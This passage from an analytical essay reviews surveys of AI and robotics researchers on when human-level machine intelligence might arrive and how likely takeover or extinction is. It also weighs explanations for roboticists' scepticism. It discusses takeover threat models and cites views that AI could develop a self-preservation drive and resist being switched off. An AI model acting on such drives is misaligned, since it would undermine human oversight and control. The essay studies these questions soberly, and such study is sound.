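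These surveys include questions about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive and questions about how good or bad the result will be, which are easy to confuse. HLMI usually means a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Brooks's 2014 essay was mostly about dates, whereas the claims about hands, upkeep and factories are about what a machine could do once it existed. Working with robots might therefore lead someone to expect HLMI later, to fear it less, or both.

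In Kruel's interview series, Nils Nilsson, a Stanford pioneer of planning and robotics, gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do about 80% of human jobs by 2050. He thought such a machine had a 90% chance of making itself vastly superhuman within five years. Yet he put the chance of badly made AI causing human extinction this century at 0.01%.

### The Kruel interviews

Kruel revised his questions between 2011 and 2013. In the final version, he asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. He also asked how much harder it would be to build something substantially better, whether humans would always play an important role in research, and how likely a roughly human-level AI was to make itself vastly superhuman within hours, days or five years. The last two questions were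 how important it was to study the risks beforehand, and how likely a self-modifying AI that nobody had proved safe was to cause human extinction within 100 years.

AI Impacts, a research group that collects forecasts about AI, summarizes interviews with 37 experts in *Kruel AI Interviews*. Twenty gave a full set of dates by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI, and the median dates were 2025, 2035 and 2070. Most respondents seem to have found human extinction from AI implausible.

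Three of them answered an earlier version of the questions together. It asked about "roughly human-level" intelligence and set no time limit on extinction.

| Respondent | Main field | Human-level AI (50% chance) | Superhuman within five years of that | Extinction from badly made AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brandon Rohrer, Sandia National Laboratories | Robotics | 2052 | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Tim Finin, University of Maryland | Computer science | In 100 years | 1% | 0.001, or 0.1% |
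| Pat Hayes | AI | Called the question unanswerable | Zero | Zero |

Rohrer, the roboticist, was not clearly more doubtful than the other two. His estimate of "under 1%" could be as high as 0.9% or lower than Finin's, and he expected human-level AI decades earlier than Finin did. He called his answers "wild-ass guesses". His work may have influenced what he counted as progress, because the milestone he suggested was a robot that could learn from experience in a complex, unstructured environment. He thought human-level intelligence might be 20 years away once such a robot existed.

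Hayes wrote that nanotechnology could make far-reaching changes to the physical environment, whereas AI posed "no such threat". David Plaisted, a computer science professor at the University of North Carolina, also raised a physical objection. He thought rapid self-improvement would require robots that could build or modify their own hardware. Neither man was a roboticist, so such objections did not come only from people who built robots.

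Kruel also printed replies from 11 people who had declined to answer or did not want to be named. One wrote, "I am a roboticist and not a futurist", and said they generally avoided speculation. Declining to forecast is different from predicting that nothing will happen. Another was unwilling to state a firm opinion publicly but might be more forthcoming "in private in a bar". If roboticists were especially reluctant to speculate, the few who did answer may have been unusual.

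Too few roboticists took part in the series to support a claim about their field. Even if only 5% of all roboticists would have answered "under 1%", one chosen at random would give that answer one time in 20, so Rohrer's reply is weak evidence of what the rest thought. If half the field shared his view, five roboticists chosen at random would all share it about 3% of the time (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03), so it would take about five unanimous roboticists to give reasonable evidence that most of the field agreed. Kruel also did not choose people at random. AI Impacts sorted the 27 participants with the most detailed answers into ten researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI), 13 other AI researchers, one futurist and three people who fitted none of these groups, with no separate category for roboticists.

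The question about extinction is also a poor measure of belief in takeover, because someone who expected machines to take over but let people survive could give extinction a probability near zero. The AI researcher Michael Dyer told Kruel that the loss of human dominance was "a foregone conclusion" and gave it a probability of 100%. He thought people would avoid extinction only if "our robot masters" decided to keep some of them.

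### Robotics experts and AI experts on dates

Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, made the closest direct comparison of the two fields. For *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), he surveyed 101 robotics experts and 200 AI experts between 20 January and 5 February 2017. The robotics experts were Fellows of the IEEE's robotics society or had published at its conference, ICRA. The AI experts had published at one of two general AI conferences. For comparison, he also surveyed readers of an article on the news website The Conversation.

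All respondents marked which of 70 occupations were likely to be at risk of automation within two decades. They then chose the years by which they thought there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

| Group | Occupations at risk (mean) | HLMI, 10% chance (median) | HLMI, 50% chance (median) | HLMI, 90% chance (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics experts | 29.0 | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
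| AI experts | 31.1 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Non-experts | 36.5 | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The difference of 2.1 occupations between the two expert groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.096). If the fields did not really differ, about one pair of samples in ten would still show a gap at least this large. The standard deviations Walsh gives imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 fewer occupations for the AI experts to 4.6 more. The fields may therefore still differ modestly, but a large difference is unlikely. The two expert groups' answers were much closer to each other than to the public's.

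The dates also show no clear difference. Robotics experts gave an earlier median than AI experts for a 10% chance of HLMI, but later medians for 50% and 90%. Walsh estimated the medians, including 2061 and 2065, by interpolating between the available dates, because respondents' only choices between 2040 and 2100 were 2050 and 2075.

A few people's answers can shift a median estimated with this method by several years. For example, if 40% of a group chose 2050 or earlier and 60% chose 2075 or earlier (invented percentages), the estimated median would fall halfway between the two dates, in about 2062. It would move by four years if about 3% of the group, or three people out of 101, changed their answers. The medians for a 90% chance are even less reliable because the last dated option was 2100, so any later median depends on the year chosen to stand for "after 2100".

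Walsh's survey provides some evidence that working with robots did not greatly delay the dates by which researchers expected HLMI. Roboticists' date for a 50% chance of HLMI was only four years later than that of other AI researchers. Walsh's definition of HLMI covers most human professions, many of which require skilled hands, so the gap should have been much larger if years of struggling with grippers had convinced roboticists that machines would take far longer.

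But Walsh didn't ask about takeover or whether HLMI would be dangerous, and two people who expected it in the same year could still disagree completely about what would happen next. The survey also came two years after the end of 2014, and either group could have changed its views after the prominent advances in deep learning during that time.

The survey also drew its AI experts from general AI conferences, which publish work on planning, logic and search as well as machine learning, so it compares roboticists with AI researchers as a whole. Walsh kept sending questionnaires to robotics experts until he had at least 100 replies, and does not report what proportion answered.

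Walsh describes an earlier survey that shows how easily a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive can be mistaken for a judgment about its danger. In March 2016, Oren Etzioni, who had written the early reply to Brooks on embodiment, asked 193 Fellows of AAAI when they thought we would achieve superintelligence. Eighty replied, including Brooks and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. None chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni had asked about timing, but the headline on his article said the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

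### How bad would it be?

Müller and Bostrom (2016) did ask about the outcome, in a survey reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013 they sent a short questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups, and 170 replied. Respondents assumed that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist at some point and divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

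| Group | Replies | Response rate | HLMI, 50% chance (median) | Extremely bad outcome (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek Association for AI | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 18% |

The philosophy conference group and the most-cited authors gave dates only two years apart, but the philosophy group thought a catastrophe was more than twice as likely. A survey only about dates, like Walsh's, would have found almost no difference between them.

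The AGI group supplied 42% of the answers, and without them the average probability of an extremely bad outcome falls from 18% to about 12%. People who attend a conference on building general intelligence presumably think it is possible, and they were also the most willing to reply. Bostrom and his co-author Vincent Müller had organised or hosted the conferences that two of the four groups attended, and those two groups gave the highest estimates of catastrophe.

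These results don't show what roboticists thought as a group. The questionnaire listed eight home disciplines, but robotics was not one of them, and only six people chose engineering outside computer science. Respondents also picked the research approaches they thought would contribute most to HLMI. About 35% included "embodied systems" and 4% included robotics. Müller and Bostrom had wondered whether people who considered embodied systems crucial would expect HLMI later, but they found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and their later answers. Choosing "embodied systems" is a much weaker commitment than Brooks's view, so this result counts only a little against the idea that believing in embodiment leads to doubt.

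Some people objected to the questionnaire itself. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of AI, refused to take part because he considered it biased and thought any talk of imminent superintelligence misguided. If many sceptics did the same, the published averages would be too high. To check, Müller and Bostrom wrote again to 28 people who had not replied. Three answered, and the two from the most-cited group expected HLMI earlier than their colleagues did. Three replies are far too few to settle the matter, and people like Dreyfus would probably have refused again.

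Respondents also had to assume that HLMI would exist when they answered the question about its outcome. Suppose someone thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of ever existing and a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe if it does. That person would answer 10%, although their overall probability of catastrophe from HLMI is 5%. A roboticist who doubted that HLMI would ever arrive could therefore give the same answer as someone who expected it soon. Respondents could also have taken "existential catastrophe" to mean either machines taking power or people misusing them.

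### Machine learning authors in 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) provides the best evidence about machine learning researchers near the end of the period. In May and June 2016, Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had published at the field's two leading conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 (21%) replied. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that high-level machine intelligence would be extremely bad for humanity (for example, human extinction) and a further 10% chance that it would be bad on balance.

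That 5% is a median, while the 8% from the most-cited authors in the earlier survey is a mean, so the two are not directly comparable. A few very worried people can raise a mean a great deal without changing the median. If nine people answer 2% and one answers 90%, the median is 2% and the mean is almost 11%.

Grace and colleagues also asked about Russell's argument that a machine will push whatever its goal leaves out to an extreme. About 70% of respondents thought the argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem. But 63% thought the problem was less valuable to work on at the time than others in the field, and about 8% thought it was more valuable. Many machine learning researchers therefore seem to have shared LeCun's view that the danger was serious but not urgent. Half of respondents thought the intelligence explosion argument was unlikely to be broadly correct, and 29%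 thought it was likely to be.

Respondents had fewer citations and fewer years in the field than a random sample of people who had not replied. This may not have affected the forecast dates for HLMI much, since neither citations nor seniority predicted when respondents expected it. But it is unclear whether the more senior people who did not reply were less worried.

The wording of a question could change the answers by decades. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) used a stricter definition of HLMI, in which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. People who were asked directly about HLMI put a 50% chance about 40 years away. Others were asked first about several occupations and then about the automation of all occupations, and their median was 90 years. A machine that can do every task can also do every job, so the date for automating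 all occupations should not be later than the date for HLMI. The 50-year difference is more than ten times the gap between Walsh's roboticists and AI experts.

Kruel's change of wording could have affected roboticists' answers in particular. His final version asked about skill in science, mathematics, engineering and programming, and a machine could have much of that skill without hands. Müller and Bostrom asked about most professions, which would include nurses and plumbers. Someone who expected clever software soon and good robot hands much later could give Kruel an early date and Müller and Bostrom a late one without contradicting themselves.

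Forecasts also varied by where researchers had studied. Those who had done their first degrees in Asia gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had done theirs in North America. As a rough illustration, if one profession had 10 percentage points more North Americans and 10 fewer Asians than another, this 44-year gap alone could make its average forecast about four years later. Walsh does not report where his two groups of experts came from, so their backgrounds could have created or hidden a difference of the size he found.

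Machine learning researchers also expected robots to master some physical skills soon. Their median forecast was under six years for folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant, and about 43 years for routinely coming up with and proving theorems fit for the best mathematics journals. Only about 30 people answered each question. The respondents had overlooked Moravec's paradox, and ten years later AI was proving major theorems while robot hands remained clumsy.

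Respondents also answered a question about whether people's fears about AI came from misunderstandings. Of the 74 who described a misunderstanding, 11 mentioned the belief that AI would control people or come into conflict with them, and 13 thought people underestimated how far away general AI was at the current pace. None of AI Impacts' categories concerns bodies, electricity or factories, though some answers filed under "other" might. This fits the interviews with machine learning sceptics.

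### Michie's question about takeover

An early opinion poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence included a question about the risk of an eventual "'takeover' of human affairs by intelligent machines". Donald Michie, who directed a machine intelligence department at the University of Edinburgh, published the results in *Nature* in 1973, in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*. About half of those who answered the question called the risk "negligible". Most of the others called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming".

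Nearly half the specialists who answered in 1972 considered the risk more than negligible, long before Moravec or Bostrom wrote about it. However, Michie does not say how many specialists answered this question, and anyone who thought the risk was small but worth attention would have had trouble choosing between "negligible" and "substantial".

Respondents generally did not expect computers to reach adult human intelligence soon. Müller and Bostrom reprint their answers as 1% for ten years, 17% for 20 years, 19% for 50 years and 25% for more than 50 years. These figures add up to only 62, so they are probably numbers of people, not percentages. If so, about 70% of those who gave a date chose 50 years or more.

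AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself. The historian Rosamund Powell found archival evidence that he at least used the same questions elsewhere. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell 2023) describes a meeting on the social implications of machine intelligence that Michie organised at Lake Como in June 1972. He gave participants two copies of the questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last, perhaps to see whether the discussion changed their minds.

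The poll results do not separate roboticists from other computer scientists, and in 1972 the distinction would often have made little sense. Michie's department, for example, worked on programs for recognising objects, stacking rings on pegs and automatic assembly. He anticipated Moravec's paradox when he wrote that because everyone is a "Grandmaster" at finding their way around and using their hands, people wrongly assume that these things are simple. Research in robotics, he added, was "a swift and certain cure" for this assumption. He knew how hard robots were to build but still thought takeover was worth discussing.

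Michie reports that the Como group also pictured computer networks running a city's electricity, telephones, sewage and police. People might come to depend on systems that they could no longer fully understand or control. This reverses the upkeep claim, the usual argument that machines need people to keep the power on.

The participants still preferred to wait, saying it was too early to speculate. Powell argues that this claim was disingenuous, partly because they feared for their funding. Michie knew that a forthcoming government report would recommend moving money away from "building robots". A researcher in that position might play down the dangers in public or avoid the subject altogether. An anonymous questionnaire could reduce this pressure, but most of the interviews Kruel published were signed.

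### Later surveys

Surveys since 2016 have become much larger, but none up to 2026 appears to report roboticists' views on AI risk separately from those of machine learning researchers. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019) describes surveys that asked AI researchers whether an existential threat to humanity was relevant to the development of AI. Some respondents had published at ICRA or IROS, the two main robotics conferences. The results group them with people from computer vision and several other fields, and this combined group made up only 23% of the sample.

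AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take part in a further survey in 2023. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, half the respondents gave at least a 5% chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Disempowerment is closer to takeover than extinction is, since people might survive it. Dietterich declined to take part after reading the questions because he thought many of them assumed the outlook of people who already feared an existential risk.

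AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers a related criticism, that unworried people may have quit the survey partway through. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished. Even if everyone who dropped out had been among the least worried, the median would still have been 5%. But this calculation leaves out anyone who never answered a question, and Dietterich's refusal shows that some researchers declined to take part because of the survey's approach.

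A survey by University College London (UCL) suggests much less concern. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* Karanam, a member of the team, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only about 3% named existential risk when asked the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, and another 4% named the problem of aligning or controlling AI. The share naming existential risk was about the same in universities and in industry, but Karanam gives no separate figure for roboticists.

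The UCL result does not contradict the 2023 survey. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about fraud or lost jobs, which seem almost certain to affect someone. Neither question neutrally measures how afraid researchers are, because asking for their greatest worry shows their priorities, and asking for a probability may make them consider a danger they would not have mentioned.

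Suppose 30% of machine learning researchers and 20% of roboticists thought takeover a serious risk. A survey comparing the two professions directly would need about 290 replies from each to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Grace and colleagues received 352 replies from machine learning authors in 2016. Sending robotics authors the same questions, plus one about takeover, might have been enough.

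## Possible reasons for the roboticists' doubts

Even if a survey found that roboticists doubted takeover more than machine learning researchers did, it would not show why. Brooks gave the lack of a body as one of his reasons for not worrying, but the reason someone gives for a belief may not be what caused it. A person might start to doubt takeover because respected colleagues laugh at the subject and only later find a good argument, such as one about batteries, in which case refuting the argument would not remove the doubt.

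Working with physical robots is therefore only one possible explanation for roboticists' scepticism. Each explanation leads to a prediction about who should be most dismissive and to a further prediction that someone could check.

| Possible cause | Who should be most dismissive | What else should be true |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI needs a body and infrastructure | Robot builders, especially those who defend embodiment | Their doubts ease as robots become more dexterous and reliable |
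| Experience of machines that fail | People who have spent years repairing unreliable systems, robotic or not | Makers of dependable machines doubt less |
| Reluctance to speculate | Scientists who depend on grants and public trust | They sound more dismissive in public than in private |
| More urgent concerns | People who study the harm machines already do | They rank takeover low without calling it impossible |
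| A different picture of takeover | People who imagine hostile robots | Learning about loss of control changes their minds |
| Long timelines | People who expect HLMI latest | People who expect HLMI in the same year agree about the danger |

### Bodies and infrastructure

The embodiment explanation fits Brooks well. He had defended embodiment for more than two decades before he wrote about malevolent AI, and he listed dexterous hands among the things such an AI would need. The explanation does not fit Moravec, who agreed with Brooks that perception and movement were the hard part of intelligence but expected faster computers and lighter batteries to solve the problem by about 2040.

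In Kruel's interviews, the roboticist Rohrer put the chance of human extinction from badly made AI at under 1%, while Hayes, who was not a roboticist, put it at zero. If building robots were the main source of doubt, Rohrer should have been the more dismissive of the two. Two people's answers are weak evidence about their professions, but Hayes also raised a physical objection, that AI could not change the environment the way nanotechnology could. A person can therefore doubt AI's physical power without experience of building robots.

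People with no particular connection to robots had a similar disagreement. In *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) brought together 11 people who feared an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who doubted it. Nine of the doubters were not AI specialists but superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. One of the groups' main remaining disagreements was whether killing every human would remain difficult even for an advanced AI.

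The AAAI panel's joint report did not mention bodies or power stations. This is only weak evidence that they played no part in the panel's thinking, because the report included so little of the panel's reasoning.

Selman reported that concern grew once machines began to see, as the embodiment explanation predicts. But better perception also made machines fail less often and made human-level AI look closer, so the growing concern fits three explanations equally well.

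### Machines that fail

Robots that broke down every few hours might have made their builders sceptical without any theory about bodies. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a pattern of this kind in *Inventing Accuracy*, his 1990 study of nuclear missile guidance. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, explain it as a curve that relates uncertainty about a technology to distance from the work:

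1. The people who develop the technology have seen how messy the experiments were, so they are quite uncertain about it.
2. The people who use the results without producing them are more certain.
3. Outsiders who object to the technology, or who back a competing one, are uncertain again.

MacKenzie called the dip in the middle the certainty trough. The sociologists Brown and Michael found something similar when they interviewed people involved in xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs and tissues into humans. Those closest to the research were more aware of what might go wrong. Brown and Michael added that scientists who are raising money become users of their own results, and can sound far more certain than they do in the laboratory.

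On this account, robot builders should be less confident about robots than journalists or film-makers are, which would explain the builders' impatience with stories about uprisings. But takeover by software depends on programs that learn and plan, and machine learning researchers make those programs. A roboticist might use them or compete with their makers for grants, so the trough gives no reason to expect roboticists to be more doubtful than machine learning researchers.

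MacKenzie's curve also predicts that people close to the work will be uncertain, which is different from being dismissive. Legg, who was trying to build general AI, fits that prediction, since he would not give a single estimate of the risk of extinction. But Hayes's answer of zero expressed no uncertainty, and Brooks confidently ruled out malevolent AI for centuries. Moravec was just as confident in the opposite direction, despite his years working on the Stanford Cart.

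Later research has complicated MacKenzie's curve. In a 2005 study based on observing and interviewing climate modellers, Myanna Lahsen found it hard to separate the producers of a model from its users. She also found that modellers were sometimes worse than some users at spotting their own models' shortcomings. Robotics has the same overlap, since someone who builds a robot and installs another person's vision program in it is a producer of the robot but a user of the program. If producers can overlook faults in their own work, building a technology does not guarantee good judgement about it.

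Experience of failure can also make people more worried, as it did Bill Joy, though it reassured Jennifer Pournelle. The type of failure may matter, because a robot that breaks down usually stops, which makes failure look safe, while a faulty program may keep running and do the wrong thing. This could explain why roboticists found their machines' failures reassuring, but it is a guess that nobody appears to have tested.

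### Keeping forecasts out of science

Scientists may also have avoided the subject to protect their reputations. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) introduced the term "boundary-work" for how scientists publicly describe science to set it apart from other activities. He thought they choose descriptions that help them win authority and money, or keep politicians from interfering.

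Gieryn's main example was John Tyndall, a physicist who campaigned for public support of science in Victorian England. Tyndall's rivals included the clergy, who led national prayers against cattle plague and cholera. Against them, he presented science as factual and useful. Engineers were useful too, and many people thought they had managed without science, so when he compared science with engineering he stressed its pure and abstract theory. Gieryn found a similar shift in a 1982 report from the US National Academy of Sciences, which separated university research from military technology when arguing against secrecy rules but connected the two when arguing for more funding.

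Gieryn named three situations in which boundary-work is likely: when a profession is expanding into another's territory, when it wants to exclude rivals as amateurs or pseudoscientists, and when it wants to avoid blame and outside control. The last two appear in what AI researchers and roboticists wrote about takeover. Michael Jordan classed the singularity as philosophy and literature. Veruggio suggested that roboticists who told stories of rebellion wanted to be philosophers, and feared their stories would obstruct research. Members of the AAAI panel wanted to reassure the public before anyone had properly defined an intelligence explosion. The safety writers could be an example of expansion, since they claimed authority over the future of machines that other people were building.

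If boundary-work explains the doubts, scientists should be most dismissive when they are speaking to the public or to funders. Rohrer fits this loosely, because he called his answers guesses, which let him give numbers while keeping them separate from his science. Hayes refused to forecast a date but put the risk at zero. Moravec ignored the boundary. Brooks often makes predictions with dates, so he is not reluctant to speculate, but he published his 2014 essay for a company that sold robots to work beside people, and its customers needed to feel safe.

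A commercial or professional interest does not make a statement insincere. Gieryn denied that the scientists he studied were acting in bad faith, since science really is both pure and applied. Boundary-work applies equally to roboticists and machine learning researchers, so it could explain why both groups sounded dismissive, but not why one group would be more so. A direct test would compare what the same laboratories promised in grant applications with what they told worried journalists. If they described human-level machines as close in the applications and remote in the interviews, the audience probably influenced their predictions more than the engineering did.

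### Nearer dangers

Winfield complained that worrying about the singularity took attention away from climate change, and Sharkey worried more about care robots and armed robots than about superintelligence. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes a similar complaint, which it calls the "distraction argument", in current disputes between AI ethics and AI safety researchers. The complaint is that concern about unlikely catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from harms that AI already causes, mostly to marginalised people.

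The distraction argument is about priorities, so someone can accept it and still think takeover quite likely. It is therefore a better explanation for why the Roboethics Roadmap omitted takeover than for why individuals dismissed it. Rohrer and Hayes were estimating a probability, which should not depend on what else needs attention. The AAAI panel studied loss of control as well as nearer-term problems, so its scepticism was not simply a matter of priorities.

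The doubts may also have come first. Someone who already considers takeover impossible will naturally look for more useful problems to work on, and may later cite those problems as the reason for ignoring takeover.

### Hostile robots and unfamiliar arguments

Many roboticists, including Brooks, pictured hostile machines, while the safety writers were describing loss of control. Working with robots could have contributed to this, since people who build robots may be quicker to picture takeover as something robots do.

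If the misunderstanding caused the doubts, people who knew the safety argument should have been less dismissive. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this in a survey of 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students. Their opinions formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own and that we could always turn them off. The other group saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Uther's confidence in the off switch was still common, with about 35% of the whole sample agreeing that we could always turn AI off.

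Many respondents did not know the safety literature. About 63% had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence", Bostrom's name for Omohundro's idea about survival and resources. Among those who knew "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than people, 15% trusted the off switch, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

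The evidence that unfamiliarity with AI safety arguments explains these doubts is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Part of the correlation may come from the roughly ten respondents who were AI safety researchers, since their work leads them both to know these terms and to worry about these risks. People who find the subject silly are also less likely to read about it. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied.

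Field also ran a small experiment that tested more directly whether reading about AI raises concern. Respondents read a randomly assigned passage from Russell's "Of myths and moonshine", Joy's essay, a dramatic account of the near future, or an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. Reading more might still have had an effect, since one short passage is a small influence on a lifelong opinion.

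Rosenberg and colleagues gave participants far more time, with eight weeks to read and argue. The doubters spent a median of 80 hours and the worried group 31, and by the end each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The doubters' median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from an earlier tournament, in which four months of discussion between specialists and superforecasters hardly changed either side's views.

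None of these studies examined roboticists separately, but they suggest that explaining loss of control to Brooks in 2014 might not have changed his mind. Winfield considered a machine that starts consuming resources by accident and still thought the danger improbable.

### Dates and past disappointments

The remaining explanation is that roboticists thought powerful AI was too far away to worry about. This fits several cases. Brooks thought it was a long way off and was calm about it, while Moravec expected it much sooner and predicted a takeover. The colleagues Selman described became more concerned as progress sped up. In Field's survey, 42% still agreed that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about.

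People who agree about how dangerous HLMI would be can still give very different risk estimates if they disagree about when it will arrive. Suppose two people think HLMI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe soon after it arrived, but one gives it a 50% chance of arriving this century and the other 5%. Their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe this century would be 5% and 0.5%, a tenfold difference due entirely to timing. The results from Rosenberg and colleagues also suggest that timing matters. Over the next thousand years, the doubters gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm and the worried group 40%, much closer than their forecasts for 2100. But the longer-term question also covered more kinds of harm, including widespread misery, so the extra time may not be the only reason the gap was smaller.

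Timelines do not explain other cases. Nilsson thought HLMI might be only decades away but considered extinction very unlikely. Hayes thought the question about dates was unanswerable, so his estimate of zero cannot have depended on a date. In the survey by Müller and Bostrom, two groups that expected HLMI at almost the same time still disagreed widely about the danger. Timelines explain a difference between the professions even less well, because Walsh found that robotics experts and other AI experts gave similar dates.

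It is also unclear whether technical work determines when people expect AI to arrive. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society rest largely on beliefs about history and technological change. They divide the sceptics into weak ones, who make long-range forecasts but expect slower growth, and strong ones, who think such forecasts are impossible or not worth making. Brooks took both positions in one essay, saying that nobody knew how long AI would take and then that malevolent AI was centuries away.

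Fisher and Severini's example of a weak sceptic is Theodore Modis, who has argued with Kurzweil for years about the course of technological progress. Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off in an S-shaped curve, but says that a new one always takes over and keeps overall growth exponential. Modis thinks that overall growth will level off too. He once fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to settle at around 72% of the population, but in the United States it is now about 92% and still rising. Years of repairing robots would not help anyone choose between these forecasts. Fisher and Severini analysed published arguments without interviewing the people who made them, so their work identifies the assumptions behind the forecasts but cannot explain why anyone came to believe them.

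Roboticists' memories of earlier forecasts may matter more. The sociology of expectations is the study of how promises about a technology affect its development, for example by attracting money and recruits. The Expectations Network's *About the network* says that new fields often rely heavily on visionary claims, and that the results often fall far short of the early hype. Brown and Michael found that people close to biotechnology research, having seen xenotransplantation disappoint, were just as cautious about the promises for stem cells. People who hoped to use the results were more willing to believe that the new field would be different.

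If AI's past disappointments caused these doubts, the researchers who lived through them should be the most dismissive, whatever their profession. Brooks and Jordan had both seen several waves of excitement, and the AAAI panelists called their field's progress disappointing. Moravec had lived through the same history, but he blamed the failures on slow computers, so he could expect the next machines to succeed. Researchers' doubts may have depended more on their explanation for past failures than on the number they had seen.

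### Evidence that could separate reasons from causes

Career choice could also explain some of the difference, because people who already believe that intelligence needs a body may be more likely to go into robotics. Suppose that half of 1,000 computer science students hold this belief, and that 20% of the believers go into robotics but only 10% of the others do. Robotics then gets 100 believers and 50 others. Two-thirds of the roboticists hold the belief, compared with 47% of the remaining students, even though working with robots has not changed anyone's mind.

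This kind of self-selection can have a very large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment from AI between 40% and 60%. The median among AI researchers in 2023 was 5%. Much of the difference is probably due to who chose to attend.

Studying researchers who changed field would help to show whether building robots causes doubt or doubtful people choose robotics. If the work causes doubt, people should become less dismissive after leaving robotics for software, and more dismissive after moving the other way. The study would need to compare them with colleagues who stayed, because opinions were changing everywhere. If the leavers' average estimate of the risk rose from 1% to 4% while the stayers' rose from 1% to 3%, changing field would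 account for at most one of the three percentage points. Andrew Ng, who went from helicopters to deep learning, is one candidate, but the study would need dozens of people, and few researchers who changed field recorded their views on takeover beforehand.

Changes of view are informative even when people stay in the same field. When language models learned to write well without bodies, Brooks admitted he was surprised but remained sceptical about much of what people expected of AI. His 2014 argument also held that takeover would require intentions and dexterous hands, so he could reasonably keep his conclusion without the argument from embodiment. If embodiment had been his only reason for doubting takeover, the models' success should have changed his view considerably.

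Letters, referees' reports and grant applications could show whether people said the same things in private. If a roboticist was already telling friends in 1995 that a mind without hands was harmless, the motive was probably not to protect a grant. One person who declined Kruel's interview offered to be more forthcoming in a bar, which hints that some people did speak differently in private. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) asks whether tensions between AI ethics and AI safety researchers come less from different values than from the disciplines that trained them. It suggests an anthropological study to find out, which would suit roboticists and machine learning researchers equally well.

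Through archival research, Powell linked the public caution of participants in Donald Michie's 1972 meeting to fears about funding. No historian seems to have gone through the papers of Brooks, Moravec or the AAAI panelists in the same way.
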